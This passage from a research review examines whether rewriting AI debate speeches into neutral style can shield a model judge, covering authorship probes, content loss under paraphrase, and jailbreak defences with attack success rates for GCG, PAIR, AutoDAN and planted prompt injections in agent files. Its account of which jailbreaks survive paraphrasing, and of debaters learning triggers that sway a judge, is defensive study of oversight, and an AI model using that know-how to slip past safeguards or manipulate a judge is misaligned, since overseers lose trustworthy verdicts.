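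Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, consider an attacker who has a bundle of rewritten posts from one account and looks for another rewritten bundle by the same person. Bundles make authors easier to identify because small clues add up. In an earlier Reddit experiment that they cite, the true author was among the attacker's top eight guesses 2% of the time with one unmodified comment and 93% of the time with 16.

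Their defence generates several versions of each post and chooses among them by looking at the whole bundle. For each candidate version *c* it calculates

*L*(*c*) = α · similarity to the author's other bundle − (1 − α) · similarity to the nearest bundles by other people

where α sets the balance. Among the versions with nearly the lowest *L*, it takes the one whose character patterns least resemble the author's other bundle. Ma and colleagues report that this makes accounts harder to link as bundles grow, compared with methods that rewrite each text separately.

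A debate rewriter that restates one speech at a time has a similar problem, because it can't detect features that its restatements of confident speeches share. Its developer could address this directly by choosing among several restatements of each speech so that the confident and less confident groups look alike. But the developer would need to know which features to balance, and could remove real differences in evidence by mistake.

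### Probes trained on rewritten text

Probes retrained on rewritten text have recovered far more than most fixed probes, though in experiments on text by language models rather than people. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*) collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier to tell which model had written each answer. They then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers in three ways and trained a new classifier on each kind of rewrite. Guessing among the five models would be right 20% of the time.

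| Version of the answers | Accuracy at naming the source model |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Paraphrasing lowered the classifier's score by about 6 points, and translation lowered it by about the same amount, even though it removed every English word. The source was still recognisable more often than not from a one-paragraph summary.

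These figures are not directly comparable with Malik and Awan's. Language models may have more regular habits than bloggers, and Sun and colleagues trained on 10,000 answers per model, while Malik and Awan had an average of 119 posts per blogger. Sun and colleagues' paraphrase prompt also asked only for the meaning to stay the same, not for a plain or professional style. With only 10 training samples, a classifier for four smaller models reached 40.3% on unrewritten answers, against 96.3% with the full set. A judge that learns from thousands of restated speeches is closer to the full-set case.

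Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, broke the surviving signal down by type. Eight models, each from a different family, answered 799 prompts, and GPT-4o mini paraphrased every answer. The researchers then stripped the formatting, capital letters and punctuation from the paraphrases, and cut up to 15 words from each end. They recomputed the features for every version and seem to have trained a separate probe on each. Random guessing would identify the right model 12.5% of the time.

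| What the probe could use | Original | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation, repetition | 52.4% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Vocabulary statistics and grammar | 60.7% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Words and character sequences | 80.1% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Embedding of the whole text | 66.0% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All four | 81.4% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

The signal is spread across several types of feature, so removing one leaves the rest. Part of it survived because the prompt told the paraphraser to preserve tone, formality, length and broad organisation. A rewriter told to write plainly should remove more. But even when the text was stripped to lower-case words with no full stops, a much harsher treatment than any judge would accept, the probe still identified the right model more than half the time.

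Modarres and colleagues also compared each answer with the other models' answers to the same prompt by subtracting the average embedding of all eight answers from its own. This raised the embedding probe's accuracy on the paraphrased and stripped texts from 41.9% to 59.4%. A debate judge can make a weaker version of this comparison, since it reads two speeches on the same question.

In self-play, both debaters are copies of one model, so knowing the source model would not help the judge. Two versions of a model are also often hard to tell apart. A probe for telling Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B was right 62.1% of the time on original answers and 54.7% after paraphrasing and stripping, compared with 50% for guessing. But a Mistral model and a smaller model distilled from it could still be told apart 83.1% of the time after the same treatment.

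The judge could exploit differences in how the copies write when they defend right and wrong answers. Neither experiment tested that, but they show that a model's habits can survive a paraphrase, so a debater's habits might too.

### What the probes recover

After a rewrite, a text still reflects the writer's topics and arguments, its original structure, and the rewriter's own habits. The rewriter should keep a debater's arguments, may have to change the structure, and needs to apply its own habits evenly.

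**Topic and choice of argument.** Topic's effect is strongest in the Reuters result. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in scientific abstracts by 203 authors in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*. Their classifier identified the author of a real abstract 53.2% of the time, against 0.5% by chance. They then had a language model write a new abstract for each paper from a bullet-point outline, without access to the original abstract or anything else by the author. The classifier still identified the author 31.0% of the time.

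These style-neutral abstracts carry less of the author's wording than a rewrite would. The classifier still kept most of its accuracy, presumably because each researcher tends to keep writing about the same subjects. When Popp and colleagues instead had a model write up other people's papers in an author's style, the classifier named that author 0.3% of the time. They warn that neither the 31.0% nor the 22.2-point difference isolates content or style, since the classifier might fail on unfamiliar topics and the model might be unable to carry a style over to them.

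Both sides in a debate discuss the same question, so much of the difference in topic is gone. They still choose different arguments, so a probe that can tell two debaters apart only by the evidence they cite does not show that the rewriter failed to remove their style.

A paraphrase usually follows the original point by point, so the order of the points, the level of detail and the relative length of the parts tend to survive. Sun and colleagues attribute the success of their probes on paraphrased and translated answers mainly to meaning, but structure could explain some of it. GPT-4o tends to give long, detailed explanations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more concise ones, and a paraphrase of a long explanation is still long. Summarizing each answer in one paragraph lowered the probes' accuracy much more than paraphrasing did, although it also removed content.

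In Modarres and colleagues' experiment, the features for length and layout stayed almost as accurate when the paraphraser kept the paragraphs and lists, but lost half their accuracy when the researchers stripped the formatting. The probe was also more accurate on longer texts. On answers that had been paraphrased and stripped, it was right about 50% of the time with the full text, about 22% with the first 50 words, and about 27% with the last 50.

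A debate rewriter could hide many of these clues by giving every speech the same length and layout, but it would have to pad some speeches and cut others. Reordering the points could hide other clues but might break a chain of reasoning. Even without such instructions, rewriting can change how the parts of an argument connect. In van Nuenen's stories, connectives such as "because" and "therefore" became less frequent and abstract nouns more frequent, and connectives still declined under the voice-preserving prompt.

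A rewriting model's own habits can be faint in its output. Modarres and colleagues' probe, trained on other sets of prompts, identified the source model for 95.3% of original answers to prompts for an argument or advice, but only 35.9% of rewrites of a given passage. Accuracy on rewrites ranged from 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 12.5%, the rate from guessing, for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B. Models seem to have less room to show their habits when someone else's text fixes the content.

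The 95.3% figure is more worrying for a neutral rewriter, because debate speeches are arguments and the debaters would leave strong traces in them.

The traces a rewriter leaves do harm only if they vary with the original, and van Nuenen's stories suggest that its edits do vary. The models cut contractions heavily in transcripts of speech (*d* = −1.15) but hardly at all in written recollections (*d* = −0.11), which were already more formal. This narrows the gap between the two, as neutral rewriting should. But the amount of editing may leave a trace, for example if heavily edited texts end up with more uniform sentences than lightly edited ones. A retrained probe could detect this even if no contractions remained.

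## What rewriting costs in content as it gets stronger

Stronger rewriting removes more of a writer's style. In Malik and Awan's experiments, for example, a heavy rewrite hid the author's identity far better than a grammar check did. But stronger rewriting also gives the rewriter more chances to change what the writer claimed. Rewrites range from correcting grammar, through rewording every sentence, to reducing a text to bullet points and writing it up again. Stronger rewrites seem to change the content more, though the evidence about light editing is weaker than it first appears.

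### Model and human revisions of the same essays

The most direct comparison is in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). It uses ArgRewrite-v2, a collection of essays written by 86 university students in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student drafted an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, received comments from a human expert, and wrote a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so each student's second draft shows what a person did with the same advice.

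The models received five instructions. Two of them, to finish the essay and to expand it, add content by design. The other three were for a general revision, a grammar revision and a "minimal" one. But the minimal prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the length and not the amount of rewriting, so its results are better read as those of a full rewrite at similar length.

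The researchers embedded each draft and measured how far, and in which direction, the embedding moved between the first draft and the second. The students' revisions moved their essays a little, in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, mostly in one direction, into a region of the embedding space that no student essay had occupied.

Without the expert's comments, GPT-5 mini shifted the essays' embeddings by 0.051 when revising for grammar, 0.240 when rewriting at a similar length and 0.361 when expanding the text. The comments caused part of the shift in grammar revisions, which on a second embedding model was 0.013 without comments and 0.042 with them. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model that followed them changed more than grammar.

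These distances are a poor measure of lost meaning, because embeddings also move when only the style changes. The shared direction could reflect a shared opinion about self-driving cars or the models' usual way of writing. Even under the "minimal" prompt, the models changed the style, using 31–56% fewer pronouns and 40–87% more adjectives, while the students typically changed such categories by less than 5%. General revisions also contained 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones, so a rewriter that isn't told to write plainly may add emotive wording.

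The examples are better evidence that the meaning changed. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude, revising for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The revision drops "perhaps", adds a condition and reverses the comparison, so the reason now counts against the conclusion.

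Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed the writer's conclusion even under the grammar and minimal prompts. They give examples but no rate, so "frequently" could mean one essay in five or one in fifty. They also report that the revisions drifted towards supporting self-driving cars, and a drift like that would favour one side in a debate.

The paper's most quoted figure comes from a different experiment, in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who had a chatbot write much of the text were neutral 68.9% more often than essays by people without one. This experiment is weaker evidence about rewriting, because participants chose how heavily to rely on the chatbot and had no finished argument for it to preserve.

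### What happens to claims and premises

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, looked more closely at the parts of an argument. They had models improve student essays, including the ArgRewrite-v2 drafts, and very short arguments in English and German. They then scored the results on 57 measures: 14 of vocabulary, 15 of sentence structure, 22 of meaning, 2 of persuasiveness and coherence, and 4 that count claims, premises and other components.

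The models shortened the essays by 5% to 37% on average, using longer words and fewer sentences, but lengthened the very short arguments by about 40%. The largest model's rewrites were slightly more neutral in tone, with average positivity falling from 13.2% to 11.4%. Many individual texts shifted much more, with 46% becoming clearly more negative and 27% clearly more positive.

Rewriting the students' first drafts reduced the number of sentences that a classifier labelled as premises by 4.88 per essay. For third drafts, the reduction was 8.90. Most of these premises are probably still in the essays, because two premises merged into one sentence count only once. The largest model merged sentences 5.51 times per first draft and deleted only 0.31 of a sentence outright. The classifier is also wrong about a quarter of the time.

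The models had a different problem with short arguments, adding an average of 1.13 claims to each, presumably because there was so little text to improve. A debater who makes one good point in three sentences might have two points after such a rewrite.

Huber and Niklaus conclude that "semantically the texts do not change", while acknowledging that they did not assess content in depth. But when they read ten texts per dataset, they found that the largest model sometimes invented extra references when the original cited some. The same model left alone a dubious claim that self-driving cars might get confused and drive down stairs. That is a flaw in an editor, but a debate rewriter should leave such claims alone, because the opponent should be the one to attack a bad argument.

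The prompts asked for better arguments, and persuasiveness scores rose for nearly every model and dataset. A neutral rewriter would have a different instruction, so these results indicate what models do to an argument when they have freedom, and probably overstate the damage a stricter prompt would do.

### Restating a text from an outline

Rewriting a text from notes is among the strongest forms of rewriting. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions condense 4,000 scientific abstracts into bullet points and then expand the points into new abstracts. They produced the 91,953 rewrites to test detectors of machine-written text, but they also checked how much of the content survived.

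Measured by embedding similarity, the rewrites kept nearly all of the original content. Each model's average similarity was between 0.899 and 0.946, compared with 0.109 for two unrelated abstracts. The average share of the original's numbers that reappeared in the rewrite ranged from 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick to 90.4% for Muse-Glimmer, although the median rewrite kept all of them for every model.

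Those figures overstate how well the models preserve numbers, because the 32% of abstracts with no numbers scored 100%. Leaving those abstracts out lowers the averages to about 63% and 86%. With them included, the median would be 100% even if the models kept every number in only about a quarter of the other abstracts.

The counting method somewhat exaggerates the loss, since a model that turned 0.37 into 37% got no credit for keeping the number. The prompt also gave models a reason to leave numbers out, because it asked them to explain the work to a general reader in at most 250 words. Even so, a typical abstract with numbers contained only two different ones, so losing one matters. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Terra, from June 2026, kept the smallest share of names and capitalised technical terms, at 70.4%.

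### Good averages and bad single cases

Rewrites of restaurant reviews clearly show the gap between the average result and a single rewrite. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) studies which features of a text cause an outcome, such as how many students enrol after reading a course description. This requires changing a text's style while holding its content fixed. Wibisono and Wang's system splits a text's embedding into a content part and a style part, combines the content of one text with the style of another, and decodes the result into a sentence.

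In one experiment, ten short reviews were each rewritten in the styles of 100 others, and a sentiment model scored the results from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). For nine of the ten reviews, the average score had the correct sign. The tenth complained of "extremely over salted" chicken, but its rewrites averaged +0.53. The sentiment model may have misscored some of them, but individual sentences show that the rewriting also changed the sentiment. A review praising the Kung Pao Chicken at Ming's Oriental Bistro became "Ming's Kung Pao Bistro Chicken of East Bistro tastes like perfectly stale butter", and a review that called a Pad Thai awful became one that called it incredible.

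The system did worse on real news headlines, where it had learned to treat grammatical structure as style. It rewrote "Court rules NY Democrats gerrymandered district boundaries" as "NYC: Democratic Policy Delivers to Neighborhoods in New York City", replacing a ruling against the party with praise for its policy. Editing embeddings is a cruder method than prompting a large model, so these error rates don't carry over to the debate proposal.

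Prompted models make subtler mistakes. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that a model told to preserve meaning still tended to hedge numbers, changing "30%" to "roughly 30%". The hedge makes the claim harder to refute, because a true figure of 27% disproves "30%" but not "roughly 30%". Human annotators in the same study often disagreed about whether a rewrite had kept the meaning.

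A small change can also make a claim easier to refute. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers to sound more or less confident, with strict rules against altering the content. They illustrate the method on their own introduction, where the confident version changes the claim that papers in different styles "also differ" in content and quality to the claim that they "invariably differ". A single exception would refute the second claim but not the first.

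An average can't reveal this kind of damage. Suppose a rewriter garbles one claim in every hundred, at random, and a debate contains 40 claims. It preserves 99% of the content on average. The chance that it garbles at least one claim in the debate is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

so a third of debates contain a damaged claim. Most of those claims won't matter, but an argument often rests on one or two facts, as the earlier bridge argument rested on its 4 mm crack.

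Random rewriting errors hurt each side about equally often, so over thousands of training debates they mostly add noise, though they can still decide an individual verdict. Errors that consistently favour one side, like the drift towards self-driving cars, would not average out, because they would push every debate on the topic in the same direction.

### Strength against loss

The table covers studies that measured changes in both presentation and content. Their order, from lighter to heavier rewriting, is a rough judgement.

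| Rewrite | Study | Change in presentation | Change in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced to neutralise a sentence | Pryzant and colleagues | Bias rating down 0.42 to 0.47 (scale −2 to 2) | Meaning changed by 0.76 to 1.00 (scale 0 to 4) |
| Paper made more confident | Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Hedges per 1,000 words from 1.5 to 0.8 | Factual consistency 0.965 out of 1 |
| Paper made less confident | Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Hedges per 1,000 words from 1.5 to 13.6 | Factual consistency 0.895 out of 1 |
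| Argument rewritten, model trained mainly for similarity | Ziegenbein and colleagues | Appropriateness rated 2.70 out of 5 | Meaning kept: 4.75 out of 5 |
| Argument rewritten, model trained only for appropriateness | Ziegenbein and colleagues | Appropriateness rated 3.77 out of 5 | Meaning kept: 2.65 out of 5 |
| Complaint restated in a plain style | Priest | Effect of education on decisions down 94% for one model | Checkers flagged 3.3% or 11.7% of rewrites |
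| Essay rewritten at a similar length | Abdulhai and colleagues | Pronouns down 31% to 56% | Embedding shift of 0.225 to 0.312 |
| Student essay improved freely | Huber and Niklaus | Text 5% to 37% shorter, with longer words | 2.5 to 8.9 fewer premise sentences |

The rows use different units, so you can learn little by comparing values down a column. The cleanest comparison is between Ziegenbein's two rows, which come from the same model trained with different rewards. One row is about one point higher on appropriateness and about two points lower on preserved meaning, though part of that trade-off came from the training method.

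Some rows are missing because the two measurements they need come from separate studies. For restating a text from an outline, Popp and colleagues measured how well a classifier could still identify the author, while Nakajima and Mizuno measured which details survived. They used different abstracts, models and prompts, so a row combining their figures would not describe any real rewriter. The clearest figures for grammar correction have the same problem, because the authorship results come from Malik and Awan and the embedding shifts come from separate work on student essays.

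None of these studies measured leakage, because none trained a probe on the rewrites. None of them rewrote debate speeches either.

### The case for short, literal restatement

A defender of the proposal could fairly object that most of this damage comes from loose instructions, such as asking a model to improve an essay, expand it or explain it to a general reader. The debate rewriter would only restate each claim in plain words, keeping every number and qualifier and adding nothing.

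The best support comes from the 504 research papers, which Claude Opus 5 rewrote under rules that listed what must stay unchanged and required it to keep each paper's length and structure. The rewrites left between 57.1% and 80.2% of sentences unchanged but still changed the tone measurably. Scores for factual consistency ranged from 0.895 to 0.982 across four kinds of rewrite. The less confident version scored lowest, but its score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedging and boosting words such as "may" and "clearly" before scoring. Over a third of that version's shortfall from 1 therefore came from words the model was told to change.

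Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared papers with less confident versions that had nine times as many hedges. They treat this difference as style, but a debate judge has reason to treat certainty as part of the content, in which case the rewriting didn't preserve it. Their embedding similarity score was 0.998, so it barely reflected the change.

Priest's complaint rewriter is a closer match to the debate proposal, and even the stricter of the two checkers found no material change in 88.3% of its rewrites. When the models had no expert comments to act on, their grammar-only revisions barely changed the student essays. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reports that, in a small sample, 9 of 10 rewritten articles kept the key facts well enough for the researchers' purpose.

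That last result also shows the problem with requiring a restatement to be short. The rewritten articles averaged 139 words instead of 231 and kept only 52% of the named people, places and organisations. The researchers could decide afterwards which facts were key, but a debate rewriter has to decide beforehand, without knowing which name or date the other side will bring up in its reply. If a restatement has to be literal, it should probably be allowed to be as long as the original.

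A more literal rewrite leaves more of the original style in place, because a sentence kept word for word keeps all of its style. The research papers could keep most of their sentences because the experimenters wanted to change only a few features, but speeches by trained debaters may have persuasive wording in nearly every sentence.

Developers could also check the rewrites and redo the bad ones. Numbers are the easiest to check. Nakajima and Mizuno extracted them with a short text pattern, and a rewriter could run the same test on every speech and try again whenever a figure was missing. Developers could use an entailment model to look for dropped or added claims. Qualifiers would be the hardest to protect, since a rewrite that changes "roughly 30%" to "30%" would pass a test that looks only for the number.

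## Paraphrasing prompts as a defence against jailbreaks

In most of the experiments so far, a model rewrote ordinary text by bloggers, students and journalists, who weren't trying to make anything survive the rewriting. Debaters trained to win would have a reason to write speeches whose influence survives it. The closest research on hostile writers concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a language model ignore its rules, for example by fulfilling a request its developers trained it to refuse.

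One defence uses a second model to paraphrase, translate, summarise or compress the user's prompt, then gives the result to the main model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, classifies paraphrasing as input processing, a group of methods meant to disrupt an attack while keeping the model useful.

Researchers evaluate these defences by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, and the loss on ordinary tasks, which is how much worse its answers to harmless prompts become. These resemble transfer strength and content preservation, but attack success has one advantage over transfer strength because it measures whether a text still affects the model that reads it, and a debate rewriter has to pass a similar test.

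Success rates from different papers are rarely comparable, so the most informative comparisons are those within a single paper. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that the average success rate for one group of attacks was 96.0% when they looked for keywords in the answers and 2.7% when a language model graded them. The number of attempts matters too. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average success per attempt from the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the average over ten attempts is 10%, but at least one of them succeeds 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time.

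### Removing a meaningless string

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested paraphrasing against attacks that add a seemingly meaningless string to a harmful request. They had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before passing it to one of three small models. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Request with the string | The same, paraphrased | Request without the string |
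|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

For Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing brought the attack success rate back to about its level without the adversarial string. Alpaca fulfilled 95% of the harmful requests even without the string, so removing it could hardly help. The small drop to 88% came from ChatGPT sometimes refusing to paraphrase a harmful request. The defence therefore relies on the main model to refuse the request once the string is gone.

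Paraphrasing harmless instructions lowered the quality of the answers by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suspect that part of the loss occurred because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received that answer as its prompt and replied by thanking the user for the information.

### Fluent prompts

Many jailbreaks contain no strange string and work through what they say in ordinary English. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested jailbreaks with and without such strings, using 50 harmful requests for most of the attacks. They report the share of attacks that each defence stopped, but the table gives the share that succeeded, first with no defence and then with paraphrasing.

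| Attack | Kind of prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Meaningless string | 6% → 0% | 34% → 2% | 92% → 16% |
| PAIR | Fluent | 64% → 22% | 36% → 10% | 92% → 20% |
| AutoDAN | Fluent | 36% → 28% | 60% → 0% | 96% → 70% |
| PAP | Fluent, persuasive | 92% → 62% | not tested | not tested |

After paraphrasing, the meaningless strings succeeded at most 16% of the time, while fluent prompts succeeded up to 70% of the time. But paraphrasing did work against some fluent prompts. It stopped AutoDAN completely on Llama 2, and on Vicuna it worked nearly as well against PAIR as against the strings. Paraphrasing stopped only about a third of the persuasive prompts that had worked, and these are the closest to a debate speech. Wang and colleagues used a different grader for that row, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

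In one example, the paraphrase restated the whole prompt in slightly more formal English, and the model complied with it just as it had with the original. Against one fixed jailbreak text, the model was less safe with paraphrasing than with no defence.

Wang and colleagues proposed a different method, which they call backtranslation. It involves no second language and is unrelated to the back-translation used to train style transfer systems. It works as follows:

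1. The main model answers the original prompt.
2. Another model reads only the answer and guesses what the user asked for, choosing the most harmful possibility if there are several.
3. The main model receives the guessed request.
4. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt as well. Otherwise the user gets the answer from step 1.

The guessed request contains none of the attacker's wording and tends to state their aim openly. Attack success on Vicuna fell to 2% for the strings, 6% for PAIR and 4% for AutoDAN. On GPT-3.5, the persuasive prompts still succeeded 30% of the time, less than half their success rate with paraphrasing.

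*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compares seven kinds of rewriting. The system makes several rewritten copies of a prompt, has the main model answer each one, takes a majority vote on whether to refuse, and returns one of the answers from the majority. The table covers six of the paper's settings and the undefended Vicuna 13B. Its middle columns give attack success. The last two, measured on harmless prompts, give the share of specific instructions that the model followed and how often a grader preferred its answer to a reference answer.

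| Rewriting | GCG (string) | PAIR (fluent) | AutoDAN (fluent) | Instructions followed | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| Correct the spelling | 14% | 52% | 50% | 42.9% | 81.9% |
| Paraphrase | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% | 76.0% |
| Translate into French | 8% | 46% | 48% | 30.1% | 65.7% |
| Convert to Markdown | 6% | 34% | 36% | 35.8% | 60.1% |
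| Summarise | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Choose a rewrite for each prompt | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

Every method did better against the strings than against fluent prompts. Correcting the spelling barely changes an ordinary sentence, but it stopped 86% of the strings. Fluent prompts have few spelling mistakes to correct, so stopping them took a method that changes more of the text. Summarising was the best single rewrite against all three attacks, and Ji and colleagues suggest that a summary can leave out the context that misleads the model. Summarising also reduced instruction-following the most, by more than a third.

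The method in the last row avoids much of this trade-off. It uses a small network to choose rewrites for each prompt, and the network learned to favour summarising and reformatting for attacks, and spelling or tense changes for harmless prompts. This works when attacks look different from harmless prompts.

The strings carried some meaning. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 prompts that contained them, it turned the string into a readable instruction in 83 cases and dropped it in the other 17. To check whether these instructions matched what the string had meant to the model, the researchers showed people one of the model's answers and two paraphrases, and asked which prompt had produced the answer. People were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, found that ChatGPT mostly ignored the strings. A rewriter that interprets everything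 in a prompt may therefore turn an odd surface feature into an explicit statement.

Estimates of how much paraphrasing worsens answers to ordinary prompts vary with the test. Wang and colleagues had graders score answers on a scale of 1 to 10 and found that paraphrasing lowered the average from 8.71 to 8.43 for GPT-3.5 and from 6.80 to 6.69 for Vicuna. In Ji and colleagues' test, the share of instructions followed fell by about six percentage points, or an eighth. The results probably differ partly because an answer can still look good when the paraphraser has dropped a requirement that nobody checks. The share of instructions followed is more relevant to a debate rewriter because it measures whether particular details were preserved.

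### Newer defences and independent tests

Compressing a prompt can also expose the user's intent. Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *SecurityLingua*, trained a small model on about 221,000 harmless and malicious examples to decide which words of a prompt to keep and which to discard. The kept words form a short statement of what the user wants. The main model receives this statement alongside the unaltered original prompt.

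SecurityLingua cut attack success from 35% to 1%, averaged over three models and four types of attack. One type of attack accounted for about three-fifths of the undefended average, and the handwritten jailbreaks failed on all three models even with no defence. But SecurityLingua also did well against the fluent PAIR prompts, whose success rate fell from 71% to 0% on GPT-3.5 and from 34% to 2% on GPT-4. These results are consistent with the weaker ones for paraphrasing, because a paraphrase keeps a fluent prompt's disguise along with its request, while SecurityLingua separates the two and relies on the main model to recognise the request as harmful.

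Li and colleagues also measured how often different defences for GPT-4 refused ordinary exam-style questions. A filter that rejects statistically unusual prompts refused 8.3%, and SmoothLLM, which scrambles characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a vote, refused 4.1%. SmoothLLM also lowered GPT-4's average score from 69.7 to 58.0. With SecurityLingua, GPT-4 refused none of the questions and scored 72.0.

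Those numbers come from the system's developers. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, an independent audit, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences on six newer open models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. They used 100 fluent single-message prompts, mostly from public sources. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what they expected if each defence's main assumption was false. For the rewriting method of Ji and colleagues, they expected every rewritten copy to keep the harmful intent and attacks to succeed at least as often as with no defence.

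The average attack success rate was 16.00% with rewriting and 13.33% without it. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it gives no sign that rewriting helped. Four of the six models had refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so the averages depend mostly on the other two. With rewriting, attack success rose from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite 4.1.

This is much worse than the result Ji and colleagues reported, where rewriting stopped about half or more of the fluent attacks on Vicuna. The choice of prompts may explain some of the gap. Automated methods produced the fluent prompts in the 2024 experiments by searching for wording that worked on a particular model, so the attacks may have depended partly on that exact wording. The audit's prompts were not tuned to any defence, and Pratap and colleagues defined them as prompts with no short passage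 whose removal would make them harmless.

Another defence in the audit hides 30% of the words at random and has the model fill in the gaps before a vote. Attacks succeeded 10.66% of the time on average against it, the lowest rate for any defence. But while the rate halved on Granite, it rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues argue that the visible 70% of a fluent prompt almost determines the rest, so the model rebuilds the attack.

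Other recent results are consistent with the audit. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) tests a defence that transforms prompts on 33 models. The defence lowered the most common harmfulness score from 10 out of 10 to 2, but 26.9% of responses to malicious prompts still scored 8 or more. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), fluent attacks succeeded about 74% of the time without a safeguard. Only a guard model, a separate model that screens for harmful text, made a large difference, cutting the rate to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards left the rate within the margin of error of the undefended rate.

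*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, includes the closest defence to neutral rewriting in this research. The attacks are malicious instructions planted in the files and other material that an agent reads while it works. In this defence, a model first restates the material as neutral, factual information.

The tests covered five models, with attacks and tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time. Neutral restatement lowered that rate by 16.3 percentage points on average, but raised it for two of the five models. A neutral restatement of a file's contents may still include the planted instruction.

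Telling the agent not to follow such instructions worked far better, cutting the rate to 14.3%. Labelling each piece of text with its source cut the rate by 32.5 points. This gives some support to telling a debate judge to ignore delivery, but an agent can recognise an order in a file more easily than a judge can notice that a confident tone has influenced it.

### Lessons for a neutral rewriter

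The result that carries over most clearly to debate is that rewriting removes fragile triggers. A debater trained against a model judge might discover a strange string or odd formatting that changes the verdict for no good reason. Paraphrasing would probably remove most of these, since even a spelling correction disrupted the strings in Ji and colleagues' tests. A rewriter that protected the judge only against this would still be useful, because such triggers could decide a debate without giving the judge any argument to assess.

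Paraphrasing does not remove influence that comes from meaning, so persuasive devices in debate that work through their content should survive it. Defences tested against fixed attacks also tend to weaken when attackers adapt to them, as debaters in training would.

Jain and colleagues' results for Alpaca suggest another limit. Paraphrasing made Vicuna safe because Vicuna already refused most harmful requests in plain English, but it did little for Alpaca, which didn't refuse most of them. A neutral rewriter would similarly return a debate to plain English, and the outcome would then depend on how well the judge assesses plain arguments. Removing the rhetoric may remove some of the pressure on the judge to overlook an error, but it won't help the judge find an error it can't find in a plainly stated argument.

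The small side effects of the best jailbreak defences carry over less well to debate, because many of these defences don't depend on a single rewritten text. Backtranslation uses its guessed request only to decide whether to refuse. SecurityLingua leaves the original prompt in place. Semantic smoothing answers several rewritten copies, so an omission in one may not matter. A debate judge, however, reads only one restatement of each speech. Showing the judge the original as well, as SecurityLingua does for its model, would bring back the presentation that the rewriter was supposed to remove.

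A jailbreak defence can also drop text. A summary may work because it leaves out half of a hostile prompt, and if it leaves out part of a harmless one, the user can ask again. Summarising was the strongest rewrite in Ji and colleagues' comparison, but it would be among the worst choices for a debate rewriter, which can't leave text out.

Adapting the rewrite to each prompt causes a different problem. Ji and colleagues' network rewrites suspicious prompts heavily and harmless ones lightly, so little is lost on average. A neutral rewriter that did this would condense the speech it rated more manipulative and leave the other nearly intact. The condensed speech would lose more of its content, and the judge could learn to recognise the uneven editing.

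The most serious difference between this defence and rewriting debate speeches is the effect of a refusal. ChatGPT's refusals to paraphrase harmful requests strengthened Jain and colleagues' defence. But one side in a debate about a dangerous pathogen or weapon might need to describe it in detail, and if the rewriter refused to restate that speech, the judge would see only the other side's case.

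## Rewriting answers before a judge scores them

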